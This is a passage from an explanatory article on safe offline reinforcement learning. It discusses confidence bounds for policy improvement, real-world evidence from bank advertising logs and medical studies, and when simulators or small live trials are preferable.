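$$\Pr\bigl(V(\pi_I)\ge V(\pi_B)-\zeta\bigr)>1-\delta,$$

where $V$ is the mean return and ζ is an allowed loss. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a formal guarantee needs substantial data on every action in every state. In practice, users choose the minimum number of observations themselves. A minimum of 50 would not protect the robot very well, because 50 trips by "fast" contain no fall about 36% of the time.

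Errors and losses can also add up over many stages. If every candidate is bad, ten independent tests with a 5% error rate have about a 40% chance of approving at least one. Reducing the error rate for each test limits this risk. If each new policy may be 0.5 points worse than the last, ten changes could lower performance by 5 points. Keeping the floor at the original policy's performance prevents these losses from adding up.

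### Evidence from real systems

The strongest evidence from real users comes from advertising. Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh, in *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*, used logs from two banks' websites. One campaign had seven offers and about 200,000 interactions, including about 20,000 in which the bank showed a random offer. The other had twelve offers and 4 million interactions, including about 250,000 with random offers. Because these offers were random, the researchers knew the behaviour policy's probabilities and could be sure of coverage.

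They trained policies on the other visitors' data and split the random data into two parts, using one to help choose among versions of the policy and the other to compute the final lower bounds. The logs were real, but the evaluation was offline, so it could estimate how many clicks a new policy would get but did not show what would happen after a bank deployed it.

The marketing results in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* are further from live use because the researchers measured the new policies' returns in simulation. In medicine, the Seldonian test used simulated patients and the study of potassium doses by Mandyam and colleagues used real hospital records, so neither changed a patient's treatment.

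Companies use parts of this process. Jagerman and colleagues say it is common to deploy policies periodically, after a successful evaluation on held-out data. Kiyohara and colleagues describe off-policy screening followed by live A/B tests, which split users between policies. These accounts show that companies find logged data useful for choosing what to try, but not that a guaranteed bound on CVaR has prevented a disaster in a live system.

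### When to use a simulator or a live trial instead

A simulator is the better choice when failures are very rare and engineers understand their causes. The robot can fall down simulated stairs thousands of times without damage, and its engineers can vary the load, the friction and the number of people nearby. The results are only as accurate as the model, though, and engineers can check the model against logs only in situations that the robot has already met. Simulating people is harder, and Theocharous and colleagues worked from logs partly because accurate simulators of advertising customers are hard to learn.

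Logged data work best when there are many short episodes, the behaviour policy chose actions at random with known probabilities, and the relevant failures are common enough to appear. Advertising meets these conditions much better than robotics or medicine. Using an existing log also takes almost no resources, so an owner can at least reject bad candidates before trying anything else.

A small live trial is often better when a single failure is tolerable. The robot's owner could run "ramp" and stop at the first fall. If the robot fell on 4% of trips, the trial would have about a 94% chance of ending within 71 trips, with only one fall. If the robot completed all 71 trips without falling, "ramp" would pass the test on its mean. A policy that uses the ramp on a tenth of its trips would take ten times as long to collect the same evidence. But a hospital cannot use this stopping rule if the first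 failure could be a death.

Researchers can also design the trial to need fewer episodes. *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) seeks the data-collecting policy that estimates the target policy's mean most precisely while keeping expected cost within a chosen margin of the target policy's cost. The estimate is at least as precise as one from running the target policy itself. However, the cost limit depends on the target policy, so a trial of "fast" could cause as many falls per trip as "fast" would. An owner who cannot accept that many falls needs an absolute limit.
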